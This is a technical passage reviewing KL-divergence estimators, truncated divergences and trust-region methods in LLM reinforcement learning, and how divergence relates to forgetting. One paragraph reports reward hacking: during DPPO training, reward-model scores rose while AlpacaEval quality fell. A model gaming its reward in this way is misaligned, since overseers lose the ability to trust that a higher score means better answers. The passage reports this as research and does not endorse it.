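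The two gradients agree when the models are close but not when they are far apart. With k1 in the reward, the gradient's coefficient is 3.0 for an answer 20 times as probable as under the reference model, and −3.0 for one a twentieth as probable. With k3 in the loss, the coefficients are 0.95 and −19. Liu and colleagues observe that the k3 penalty barely increases as an answer becomes more probable, but can produce huge updates when the model samples an answer whose probability has fallen almost to zero.

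### Effects on later tokens

When an answer is longer than one token, a program that adds a token-level penalty to the loss at each position leaves out the effect of each token on what comes after it. Tang and Munos show that this gives only part of the gradient of the sequence-level divergence, even if every token-level gradient is correct. The full gradient multiplies each token's ∇ln p by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the answer.

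In the two-token example, a penalty on the first position alone raises the probability of A, because the reference model prefers it. But A leads to a divergence of 2.197 at the second position, while B leads to none. These effects cancel exactly, so a penalty on the sequence-level divergence does not push the probability of A up or down.

Tang and Munos measured the effect by training an eight-billion-weight Llama model to match a 70-billion-weight one, minimising the reverse KL on mathematics prompts. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. A correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and a correct sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Reducing the noise in the gradient helped further, for example by subtracting the average log ratio of the other sampled answers, which doesn't change the expected gradient. The two models started far apart in this experiment. When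 Tang and Munos instead trained the smaller model for reward, with a weak penalty towards its own starting point, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence.

*EMA Policy Gradient* argues that the token-level penalty is the better choice for long reasoning and tool use, even though it doesn't give the exact gradient of the stated objective. With a sequence-level penalty, an early token is penalised for divergence at every later token, and there may be thousands of these. In an experiment on answering questions with a search engine, an existing method with a sequence-level penalty averaged 10.6%, and a method with a token-level penalty averaged 34.8%. Both used a moving-average reference model, but they may differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

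### Placement in the reward or in the loss

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Placement | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Best of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Often unstable | Like no penalty when stable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse | Poor |
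| k3 in the loss | Stable | Below k1 in the reward |

k3 in the loss is the arrangement in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. At a coefficient of 0.05, the Qwen model with k1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher, in relative terms, than with k3 in the loss on mathematics, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

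Adding either estimate to both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, also beat using k3 only in the loss. But all the winning versions account for effects on later tokens, and k3 only in the loss does not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from that of the penalty's direction. The comparison also holds β fixed, although the same β doesn't give forward and reverse penalties the same strength. Since accuracy fell as β rose, some of the gap may reflect a stronger penalty rather than a worse gradient. Comparing the models at equal measured divergence would be a better test.

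The results for k1 in the loss vary. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with a coefficient of 0.5 and found the run almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the larger Qwen model became unstable at coefficients of 0.3 and 1, and collapsed at every coefficient when each batch of answers was used for four updates. Noise that averages zero can do no harm in one setup and ruin training in another, but it doesn't hold the model near the reference in either.

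Liu and colleagues also compared k2 and k3 in the loss. Both restrained the model, but k2 kept it closer to the reference model and made rewards vary less. Given the theory and these experiments, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are the safer defaults for a reverse KL penalty. The case against k3 in the loss is weaker, since it trains stably and some developers may want a forward penalty.

### Samples from a different model

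All of these formulas assume that the answers come from the current tuned model. Training often generates a large batch of answers and then makes several updates, so the later updates use answers from an older version of the model. The software that generates text quickly can also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical weights. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, if the tokens come from any source other than the current model, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

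The usual correction is an importance weight, which is the current model's probability of a token divided by the generating model's probability of sampling it. If the current model is twice as likely as the generating model to produce a token, that token counts double. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's KL term omits this weight.

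*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes training with k3 multiplied by the importance weight. This also corrects the gradient for on-policy samples. The weight equals 1 for these samples, but its derivative is ∇ln p, which supplies the part of the gradient that k3 in the loss leaves out. In the example, the derivative changes from −0.400 to the correct −0.549. According to the report, the uncorrected version gave unbounded weight to tokens that were much less probable under the tuned model than under the reference model, and the resulting noise degraded later samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes another way to get both the value and the gradient right, by reporting the value of k3 but updating the model with the gradient of k2.

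Weighting each token separately doesn't correct for the prefixes, which still come from the older model. Amini and colleagues give a version that weights the whole answer, but that weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the current model's probability is 1% higher at each of 1,000 tokens, the answer's weight is about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead excludes below-average answers from the reward part of the update if the current model differs too much from the model that generated them. It measures this difference with the probabilities that the generation software reported, so the measurement includes the effects of both older model weights and differences between the generation and training software.

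## Approximations that keep only the most probable outputs

Some training programs avoid sampling noise by adding up the KL terms for a few probable outputs and dropping or simplifying the rest. This introduces a systematic error that more data does not reduce, and its size depends on what happens to the neglected outputs. Suppose two models give four possible outputs these probabilities:

| Output | Reference | Tuned | Term in the forward KL |
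|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.57 | +0.031 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.285 | +0.015 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.005 | +0.149 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.050 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | **0.145** |

A and B make up 90% of the reference model's outputs, and fine-tuning has made each a twentieth less common. The rarer outputs have changed more. C has almost disappeared, and D is now three and a half times as common.

### Beam search over whole answers

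De Cao and colleagues used beam search to choose the answers for KnowledgeEditor's KL constraint. Beam search builds answers one token at a time. At each step, it extends every partial answer with every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each result, and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones. This number is the beam width. With a beam width of 5 and BART's vocabulary, it compares about 250,000 extensions per step and keeps five.

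Beam search can miss very probable answers, because it drops any answer whose opening is not among the most probable. Suppose the first token is X, Y or Z, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. X and Y each have ten equally likely continuations, and Z has only one. The answer that starts with Z has a probability of 0.32, and no other answer exceeds 0.035. A beam of width 2 keeps only X and Y after the first step, so it never finds the answer that starts with Z.

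If A, B, C and D are whole answers and the beam finds only A and B, the sum is 0.046, less than a third of the true divergence. De Cao and colleagues don't state how many answers they used or whether they rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. The answers outside the beam may have had a substantial share of the probability. BART's fine-tuning used label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability. At a smoothing of 0.1, the value De Cao and colleagues used to train the editor, a model that fits its targets perfectly gives each correct token a probability of about 0.9. A four-token answer then has a probability of about 0.66, and most of the remaining third is spread over strings that the beam never reaches. KnowledgeEditor's high retention score counts only top answers, so it can't show whether the probabilities of those strings changed.

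### One known answer

MEND replaces the set of answers with a single answer from the dataset. One of its questions asks which fictional work the character Dennis Rickman belongs to, and the answer is "EastEnders". The original and edited models both process the question and this answer. At each token of the answer, the program computes the exact KL between their next-token distributions, and then it averages over the n tokens:

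(1/n) · Σ_t KL( reference(· | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) || tuned(· | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) )

Mitchell and colleagues chose this approximation because calculating the true KL quickly takes too much computation for answers longer than a few tokens. For fact-checking, which has only two possible outputs, they calculated it exactly.

The chain rule averages over all the prefixes the reference model would write, whereas MEND's formula uses only the prefixes of one answer. Suppose A to D are first tokens and the known answer starts with A. The first position contributes 0.145 nats. Suppose also that the two models agree on the second token after A, C and D, but differ by 2 nats after B, which the reference model writes with probability 0.3. The sequence-level divergence is then 0.145 + 0.3 · 2 = 0.745 nats, while MEND's average is (0.145 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.073 nats. MEND penalises the change after B only if another training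 example starts with B.

Summing the token-level divergences over an answer sampled from the reference model would give the unbiased Rao-Blackwellised estimate from one sample. The program instead averages them over an answer from the dataset, which the reference model may rarely generate. De Cao and colleagues' BART model, for instance, got most of its questions wrong. In such cases, the penalty mostly preserves the model's behaviour after openings that it rarely generates. Averaging also makes a change at one token count for less in a longer answer.

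### The k most probable next tokens

A program can save memory by storing the probabilities of only the k most probable tokens at each position. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used k = 20 because vLLM, the program that generated their text, returns at most 20 candidates per position.

The program can then leave the other tokens' terms out of the sum, rescale the kept tokens' probabilities so that they sum to 1 in each model, or pool all the other tokens in a single "other" bucket. With k = 2 in the example, the bucket has a probability of 0.10 under the reference model and 0.145 under the tuned model.

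| Treatment of C and D | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept (exact) | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Dropped | 0.046 | −0.044 |
| Dropped, with A and B rescaled | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled in an "other" bucket | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Rescaling the probabilities of A and B gives a KL of zero because both models make A twice as likely as B. Dropping the terms for C and D without rescaling can give a negative number, as it does here for reverse KL. The proof that KL is never negative assumes that both sets of probabilities have the same total, but without C and D the totals are 0.90 and 0.855.

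A negative penalty rewards the model for moving away from the reference. The forward sum with dropped terms is lowest when the tuned model gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3, where it equals 0.9 · ln 0.9 = −0.095. At that point the model never produces C or D, so the true forward KL is infinite. The sum also has a non-zero gradient when the two models are identical, and gradient descent then lowers the logits of C and D. Using this sum as a penalty to preserve behaviour therefore trains the model to stop giving its rarer outputs.

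The derivatives with respect to the logits show how each version of the forward penalty affects the tuned model in the example. A negative derivative means the penalty pushes the logit up.

| Output | Exact | Dropped | Rescaled | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.030 | −0.087 | 0 | −0.030 |
| B | −0.015 | −0.044 | 0 | −0.015 |
| C | −0.055 | +0.005 | 0 | +0.002 |
| D | +0.100 | +0.126 | 0 | +0.043 |

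Token C's probability has fallen from 6% to 0.5%. The exact penalty pushes it back up, but dropping the less probable tokens, or pooling them into one bucket, pushes it slightly further down. Pooling treats C and D alike: because the bucket's total probability has grown, the penalty lowers every token in it in proportion to the token's current probability.

These choices also matter in distillation, where a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities. If the teacher has the reference probabilities and the loss drops C and D, the best student gives A 2/3 and B 1/3 and never produces the other two. With rescaling, the student learns that A is twice as likely as B, but not how often to produce any other output. With pooling, it learns the right probabilities for A and B and the right total for the rest, but not how to divide that total between C and D. More training on the same truncated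 probabilities can't correct these errors. They matter less in fine-tuning, because the tuned model starts with the reference model's probabilities for C and D and only has to keep them.

### Why pooling never overstates the divergence

Write P and Q for the bucket's total probability under the reference and tuned models. For each token i in the bucket, with probabilities p_i and q_i, the log ratio splits into two parts:

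ln( p_i / q_i ) = ln( P / Q ) + ln( (p_i / P) / (q_i / Q) )

Multiplying by p_i and adding up over the bucket gives

Σ_i p_i · ln( p_i / q_i ) = P · ln( P / Q ) + P · KL(reference within bucket || tuned within bucket)

The distributions within the bucket are the models' probabilities for its tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the left side is at least P · ln(P / Q), which is the log-sum inequality. The left side is what the pooled tokens contribute to the exact divergence, and P · ln(P / Q) is what they contribute after pooling. The terms for the other tokens are the same in both, so the pooled value can't exceed the exact one. Qi and colleagues use this inequality to show that their approximations are lower bounds. The pooled and exact values are equal only if fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every token in the bucket by the same factor.

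The formula also gives the exact size of the error. In the example, the reference model splits the bucket 60 to 40 between C and D, and the tuned model splits it about 3 to 97. The divergence between these two splits is 1.361 nats. Multiplying it by P = 0.10 gives 0.136, which is the difference between 0.145 and 0.009.

The pooled divergence is only a lower bound on the full divergence, so it can show that a model has drifted from the original but can't rule drift out. Assurance that the model's behaviour has stayed close to the original requires an upper bound.

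### Changes hidden in the tail

Suppose A and B keep their old probabilities exactly, while C falls from 0.06 to 0.005 and D rises from 0.04 to 0.095. The exact forward KL is 0.114 nats, but the pooled KL and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore does nothing to stop D from becoming more than twice as likely, even if D begins an insult or malicious code. With k = 20 and a modern vocabulary, the bucket contains more than 100,000 tokens, and an answer that the model almost never gives may well start with one of them.

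In one training run, Qi and colleagues found that the 20 most probable tokens had 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. For total variation, the remaining tokens therefore matter little. Qi and colleagues prove that pooling them into one bucket loses at most half the sum of the bucket's probabilities under the two models, so if both models give it 0.6%, the loss is at most 0.006.

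Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, call the pooled KL extremely tight on the same grounds, but the argument is weaker for KL because the error is the bucket's probability multiplied by a divergence with no upper limit. If the bucket has a probability of 0.6% and the divergence within it is 1 nat, pooling misses 0.006 nats per token, or 6 nats over a 1,000-token answer. The figures from Qi and colleagues don't show how often this happens, because they measure probability, not lost divergence. Finding out would require computing the full and pooled KL on the same text.

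An average can also hide large differences between positions. If nine positions in ten had no probability in the bucket, an average of 0.6% would mean an average of 6% at the others. Small probabilities also add up over a long answer. At 0.6% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains six tokens from the bucket on average. If positions are independent, about 63% of such answers contain at least one even at 0.1%.

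Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, sampled text from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model with 30 billion weights, and found that 7.8% of the sampled tokens had a probability of 1% or less. This shows that improbable tokens are a normal part of a model's text. The result is compatible with the other measurement, because a token with a probability of 1% can easily be among the top 20.

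Qi and colleagues partly address the problem by adding the sampled token to the list if it is not already in the top 20. In the example, if the program samples D, only C is left in the bucket and the value is exact. If it samples A or B, the value is still 0.009. A program could remove the bias by summing the terms for the top k tokens exactly and adding the log ratio of the sampled token if it is outside the top k. For forward KL with tokens sampled from the reference model, this estimate averages to the true divergence, and only tokens outside the top k contribute noise.

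### The binary split

The simplest approximation needs only the sampled token's probability under each model, and pools all the other tokens. If these probabilities are p and q, the binary KL is

p · ln( p / q ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p) / (1 − q) )

In the example, this gives 0.002 for A, 0.0005 for B, 0.096 for C and 0.055 for D. The reference model produces A or B nine times out of ten, so the estimate is usually 0.002 or less, although the exact divergence is 0.145. The corresponding estimate of total variation is |p − q|.

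Qi and colleagues designed the binary and top-k divergences to replace clipping in PPO. Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and they argue that this ratio is a poor measure of change when the vocabulary is large.

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Binary KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.181 |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |

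With typical clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO allows the first change and blocks any further increase in the second, although the first moves 19 times as much probability. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), ignores a token's contribution to an update if the divergence at that position is above a threshold and the update would move the token's ratio further from 1. With their KL threshold of 0.05, DPPO blocks the first change and allows the second. With a total variation threshold of 0.2, which they used in most of their large experiments, it allows both.

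Letting rare tokens change can speed up learning. The tokens that clipping blocked most often included numerals, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning. When Qi and colleagues switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a small Qwen3 model learned considerably faster. But a rule that lets a rare token become a hundred times more probable does so whether the token is useful or harmful.

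#### Results

In one test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. DPPO did, but two methods that did not limit the size of updates eventually collapsed. At most 0.5% of the updates seemed to cause this. Training became stable when the program blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability in a below-average answer after that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Training still collapsed when this threshold was raised to 0.8.

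Qi and colleagues also trained a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model against a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline model. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate was 59.4% before training. At step 150, it was 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO. By step 450, DPPO had raised the reward from 51.3 to 70.3, but the AlpacaEval scores had fallen. They attribute this to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the answers.

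DPPO was not designed to prevent this kind of drift. Like clipping, it limits divergence from the model that generated the current batch, not from the reference model. Training collapsed when Qi and colleagues made even a slight change to the point of comparison, measuring divergence from probabilities that the training software had recomputed instead of those from the software that generated the text. Their results are good evidence that truncated divergences can stabilise training, but much weaker evidence that a truncated penalty would keep a model near its original behaviour.

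The same caution applies to their comparison of the two approximations. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the binary split worked about as well as the top 20 tokens. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got the same result with a modified method in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. This suggests that the binary split, which needs less computation, is enough for learning mathematics. These results don't show whether the tail matters, because both approximations pool almost all of it and the tests measured only mathematical accuracy.

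### Follow-ups to DPPO

Mao and colleagues kept the truncated divergence but varied the threshold by position. A change to an early token affects everything after it, so they made the threshold stricter at the start of an answer and loosened it by 25% towards the end. They also gave each answer a budget for accumulated divergence, which tightens the threshold for later tokens if the earlier ones have changed a lot. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the best average score on three years of AIME problems was 38.2% with GRPO, 49.2% with DPPO and 54.8% with their method. On three smaller models, their method beat DPPO by 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points. They picked each method's best checkpoint using the same problems, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

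DPPO uses only the sampled token to decide whether an update would increase the divergence, but raising one token's logit changes the probabilities of all the others. Zhou and colleagues instead predict the change in KL from the top 20 tokens plus an assumption about the rest. Treating the rest as a single token worked about as well as spreading their combined probability evenly over the vocabulary. With the binary split, the new rule always gives the same result as DPPO's, because two probabilities that sum to 1 can only move in opposite directions.

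The new rule improved training in all four main comparisons, but its measured effect on individual tokens was small. In each of 61 runs, about 1,435 tokens were over the threshold, and the two rules disagreed on about 82 of them. Of the disputed updates that the new rule allowed, 34.2% increased the divergence, compared with 36.9% of those that the old rule allowed. The new rule did better in 38 of the 61 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

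Yao and colleagues replaced DPPO's on-off rule with a smooth penalty on the squared change in the sampled token's probability. As that change approaches the threshold, the token's influence on the update shrinks to zero. Beyond the threshold, the penalty moves the probability back towards its original value, whereas DPPO only stops moving it further away. In six experiments, the smooth penalty matched or beat the best of the other methods. Training without any limit sometimes worked well too, but accuracy dropped in three of the six.

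Ordinary KL and total variation penalties towards the model that generated the batch did worse than the squared penalty. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of those penalties. The KL gradient depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be enormous for a rare token. The squared penalty avoids this by giving rare tokens very little weight. It is about 370 times as large for a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as for a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, so a rare output can become a hundred times as common with almost no penalty.

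## Which inputs the divergence is measured on, and what it says about forgetting

A KL divergence compares two models' answers to one prompt, or their predictions after one piece of text. A single figure for two models is therefore an average over a set of inputs, and it depends on which inputs are chosen. Suppose fine-tuning on chemistry questions leaves a model 0.05 nats from the reference model on chemistry questions but 2 nats away on requests for poems. A penalty computed on chemistry questions would measure only the 0.05 nats.

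### New-task prompts, old-task prompts and general text

Reinforcement learning usually computes the penalty on the prompts it trains on, because the model has to answer those anyway. The penalty directly protects qualities of the model's answers on the new task, such as the coherence that Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep in their style experiments. It affects answers to other prompts only through the weights that all prompts share.

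In the linear model with two weights, fine-tuning on the input (1, 0) also changed the output on (0.6, 0.8). A penalty on output changes at (1, 0) can shrink that side effect only by preventing the model from learning, whereas a penalty at (0.6, 0.8) can prevent the side effect directly.

The divergence on old-task prompts measures how much the model has changed on the tasks the developer wants to protect. The prompts need no correct answers, since the reference model supplies the target, but someone has to collect them and run the reference model on them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that a general-purpose model has too many earlier abilities for anyone to collect prompts for all of them.

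Measuring the divergence on general text is a compromise. MEND, for example, computed its KL term on randomly chosen inputs. General text covers many subjects, but each only thinly, and because people wrote it, its prefixes are not the ones the model would produce when answering. A model could predict encyclopaedia articles as well as before yet no longer refuse dangerous requests.

### A bound on the loss of an old task

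Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on forgetting from the divergence on old-task prompts. Let B be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward on the old task, and H the maximum number of tokens in an answer. Let D be the average token-level forward KL, taken over old-task prompts and over prefixes that the old model writes. Then

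| change in average reward on the old task | ≤ B · √( H · D / 2 )

If a reward has range B, its average can change by at most B times the total variation distance between the two distributions over answers. By Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule, that distance is at most √(H · D / 2). Averaging over prompts inside the square root can only loosen the bound.

With accuracy as the reward, B is 1. Luo and colleagues allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens. At that length, guaranteeing that accuracy falls by no more than ten percentage points requires a D of about 0.00001 nats per token. At 0.001 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which divergence matters than for guaranteeing a real model's accuracy. A large divergence also doesn't imply a loss of accuracy, because a model can reword all its answers, adding many nats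 of divergence, and still get them right.

New-task divergence gives a similar guarantee only if the new prompts include the old ones. If a fifth of the new-task prompts are a fair sample of the old task, the old-task divergence is at most five times the new-task divergence, because the divergence on each prompt is never negative. If none of the new-task prompts come from the old task, the new-task divergence sets no limit on the old-task divergence. Luo and colleagues conclude that new-task divergence can substitute for old-task divergence only when the two sets of prompts are sufficiently similar.

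### Reinforcement learning and supervised training at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless found that new-task divergence predicted forgetting well on tasks with little obvious overlap. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with varied settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, larger models wrote the worked solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

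A model that has learned little has usually forgotten little too, so the methods were compared by the best trade-off each could reach at each level of new-task accuracy. As accuracy on the new task improved, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised training. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. Supervised training of models with 7 and 14 billion weights on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off, although the larger models started from higher scores.

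The robotics experiment used OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights that controls a robot arm. The model learned to pick up a can in a simulator, either by imitating another model's successful attempts or by reinforcement learning. The experiment measured forgetting as the drop in the model's success rate at opening and closing drawers, and reinforcement learning again preserved more of the old skill.

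### ParityMNIST

Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task, ParityMNIST, to test many possible explanations. A network with two hidden layers sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As with most language tasks, many different output distributions are perfectly accurate. The researchers first trained the network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Including checkpoints partway through training, they had about 500 models for each training method.

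They fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
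| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in hidden activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in hidden activations, L1 | 0.52 |

The L1 weight change is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch an input. When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, the models trained by reinforcement learning and those trained on two different sets of labels all fell on the same curve. The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

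The Fisher-weighted measure did much worse, although it used inputs from the old task. It is a local approximation, accurate only near the original weights, and fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for it to work. The output measures all used new-task inputs, so the table can't show whether the exact divergence on old-task inputs would have predicted forgetting even better.

In a separate analysis of individual training steps, the steps that changed the output distribution more on the digits also tended to move the weights in directions that raised the loss on clothing. This supports the idea that the two effects are linked within a training run, not only across finished models.

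For the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. They also compared how the language models represented general text, using random Wikipedia paragraphs and a similarity scale where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. At similar new-task accuracy, similarity to the reference model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

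#### The oracle labels

A correlation across runs could reflect some third factor, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence directly. For each digit, they computed an "oracle distribution", the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network's, and drew training labels from it. This distribution gives wrong answers zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the correct ones.

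Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02, and the picture shows a 4. The oracle gives each even digit 0.20, which has a reverse KL of 0.11 nats from the original. One of the ordinary label sets labels every even digit "0", which is equally accurate but has a reverse KL of 1.71 nats.

Models trained with supervision on the oracle labels forgot less than models trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

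The oracle test is strong evidence within this task, but the task favours the hypothesis. In the initial training, the correct label for each digit was a random digit of the right parity, so fitting the oracle labels requires almost exactly the behaviour the network has already learned. A language model that has to learn new facts has no solution this close to its existing behaviour.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

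Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning moves the model less because it learns from answers the model already gives. They compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate this effect from that of using wrong answers as negative examples. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from correct answers were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own output. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, trained on text from other models. The two on-policy methods stayed closer to the reference model and forgot less, whether or not they used wrong answers.

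A theorem in the same paper describes the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and A and B are correct. If we generate answers and discard every C, we get A 75% of the time and B 25%. No other distribution that is always correct has a smaller reverse KL from the model. To see this, write p for the model, S for the set of correct answers, and q for any distribution over them. Then

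KL(q || p) = KL( q || p restricted to S ) − ln p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. In the example, the minimum is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats, whereas a model that always answers B would be 1.61 nats away.

The theorem treats policy gradient training as repeatedly filtering the current model's answers and fitting the model to those that remain. If each fit is exact, the model converges to the nearest perfectly accurate distribution it can represent. The proof assumes a finite set of answers and a model from an exponential family, a class of distributions with a simple geometry that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the model gives every answer some probability and can represent a perfect solution. Taken literally, these last two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer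 exists, so the result makes sense only as a limit that training approaches.

The result also depends on the exact fit. An ordinary gradient step reinforces A more than B because the model produces A more often. In the example, many small steps on the three logits bring C down to 0.01, with A at about 0.90 and B at 0.09. The model is then 0.27 nats from its starting point, although a distribution with the same accuracy is only 0.18 nats away. The theorem allows inexact fits only if the errors have a finite total, which they don't here. Reinforcement learning therefore tends towards nearby solutions but may not reach the nearest. A small reverse KL penalty would correct this at the optimum, since it keeps A and B at their original ratio of 3 to 1.

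#### Sparse updates and rounding

Other researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, which could have explained why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores so few digits that a weight doesn't change if the update is smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its value. Reinforcement learning makes many updates that small. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared but the models performed identically, so the sparsity had not affected how the models behaved.

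### On-policy data and the KL account

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they attribute this to on-policy data and found only a moderate link with divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested each model on the other tasks, mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. After supervised training on general knowledge, the largest Llama model gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points elsewhere. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing.

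Their GRPO runs normally included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Removing it made little difference to the trade-off, except when they trained the Llama models on instruction following. So the penalty was not the main reason that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs, which had no penalty.

Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between new-task forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. For each model and task, GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of supervised training, one on a larger model's answers and one on the initial model's own correct answers. The model with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of these six comparisons.

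How much a model forgot at a given divergence also depended on the task, so no single number of nats separates safe fine-tuning from harmful fine-tuning. The small Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 nats when it trained on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, but only 0.9 points at 34.9 nats when it learned Countdown with GRPO. Pooling such different tasks probably lowers the correlation, and Shenfeld and colleagues' claim concerns models trained on the same task.

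The runs on the initial model's own answers are harder to explain. By the filtering argument, the initial model's correct answers follow the nearest perfect distribution, so training on them should cause little forgetting, as training on the oracle labels did. Yet the small Llama model lost 34.6 points when it trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions. The measured divergence may explain the loss. It was 39.3, nearly ten times the 4.1 that GRPO produced. With at most five answers per prompt and two passes through them, the model may have memorised particular answers instead of learning the distribution they came from, and so ended up farther from the initial model than that distribution is.

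Fresh samples correct for this because they come from the updated model. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting. On-policy data may therefore reduce forgetting by helping to keep divergence low. But in Chen and colleagues' simulation with two bell curves, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new task further from what the model already knew.

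*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses the same two-peak setting mathematically. Let β here be the probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap, the forward KL from the new data to the model is

ln( 1 / (1 − β) ) + KL( new data || the model's new behaviour )

The first term falls as β falls, so supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's probability to zero, even if the model has learned both behaviours perfectly. Minimising reverse KL towards a target that contains both behaviours keeps the old behaviour.

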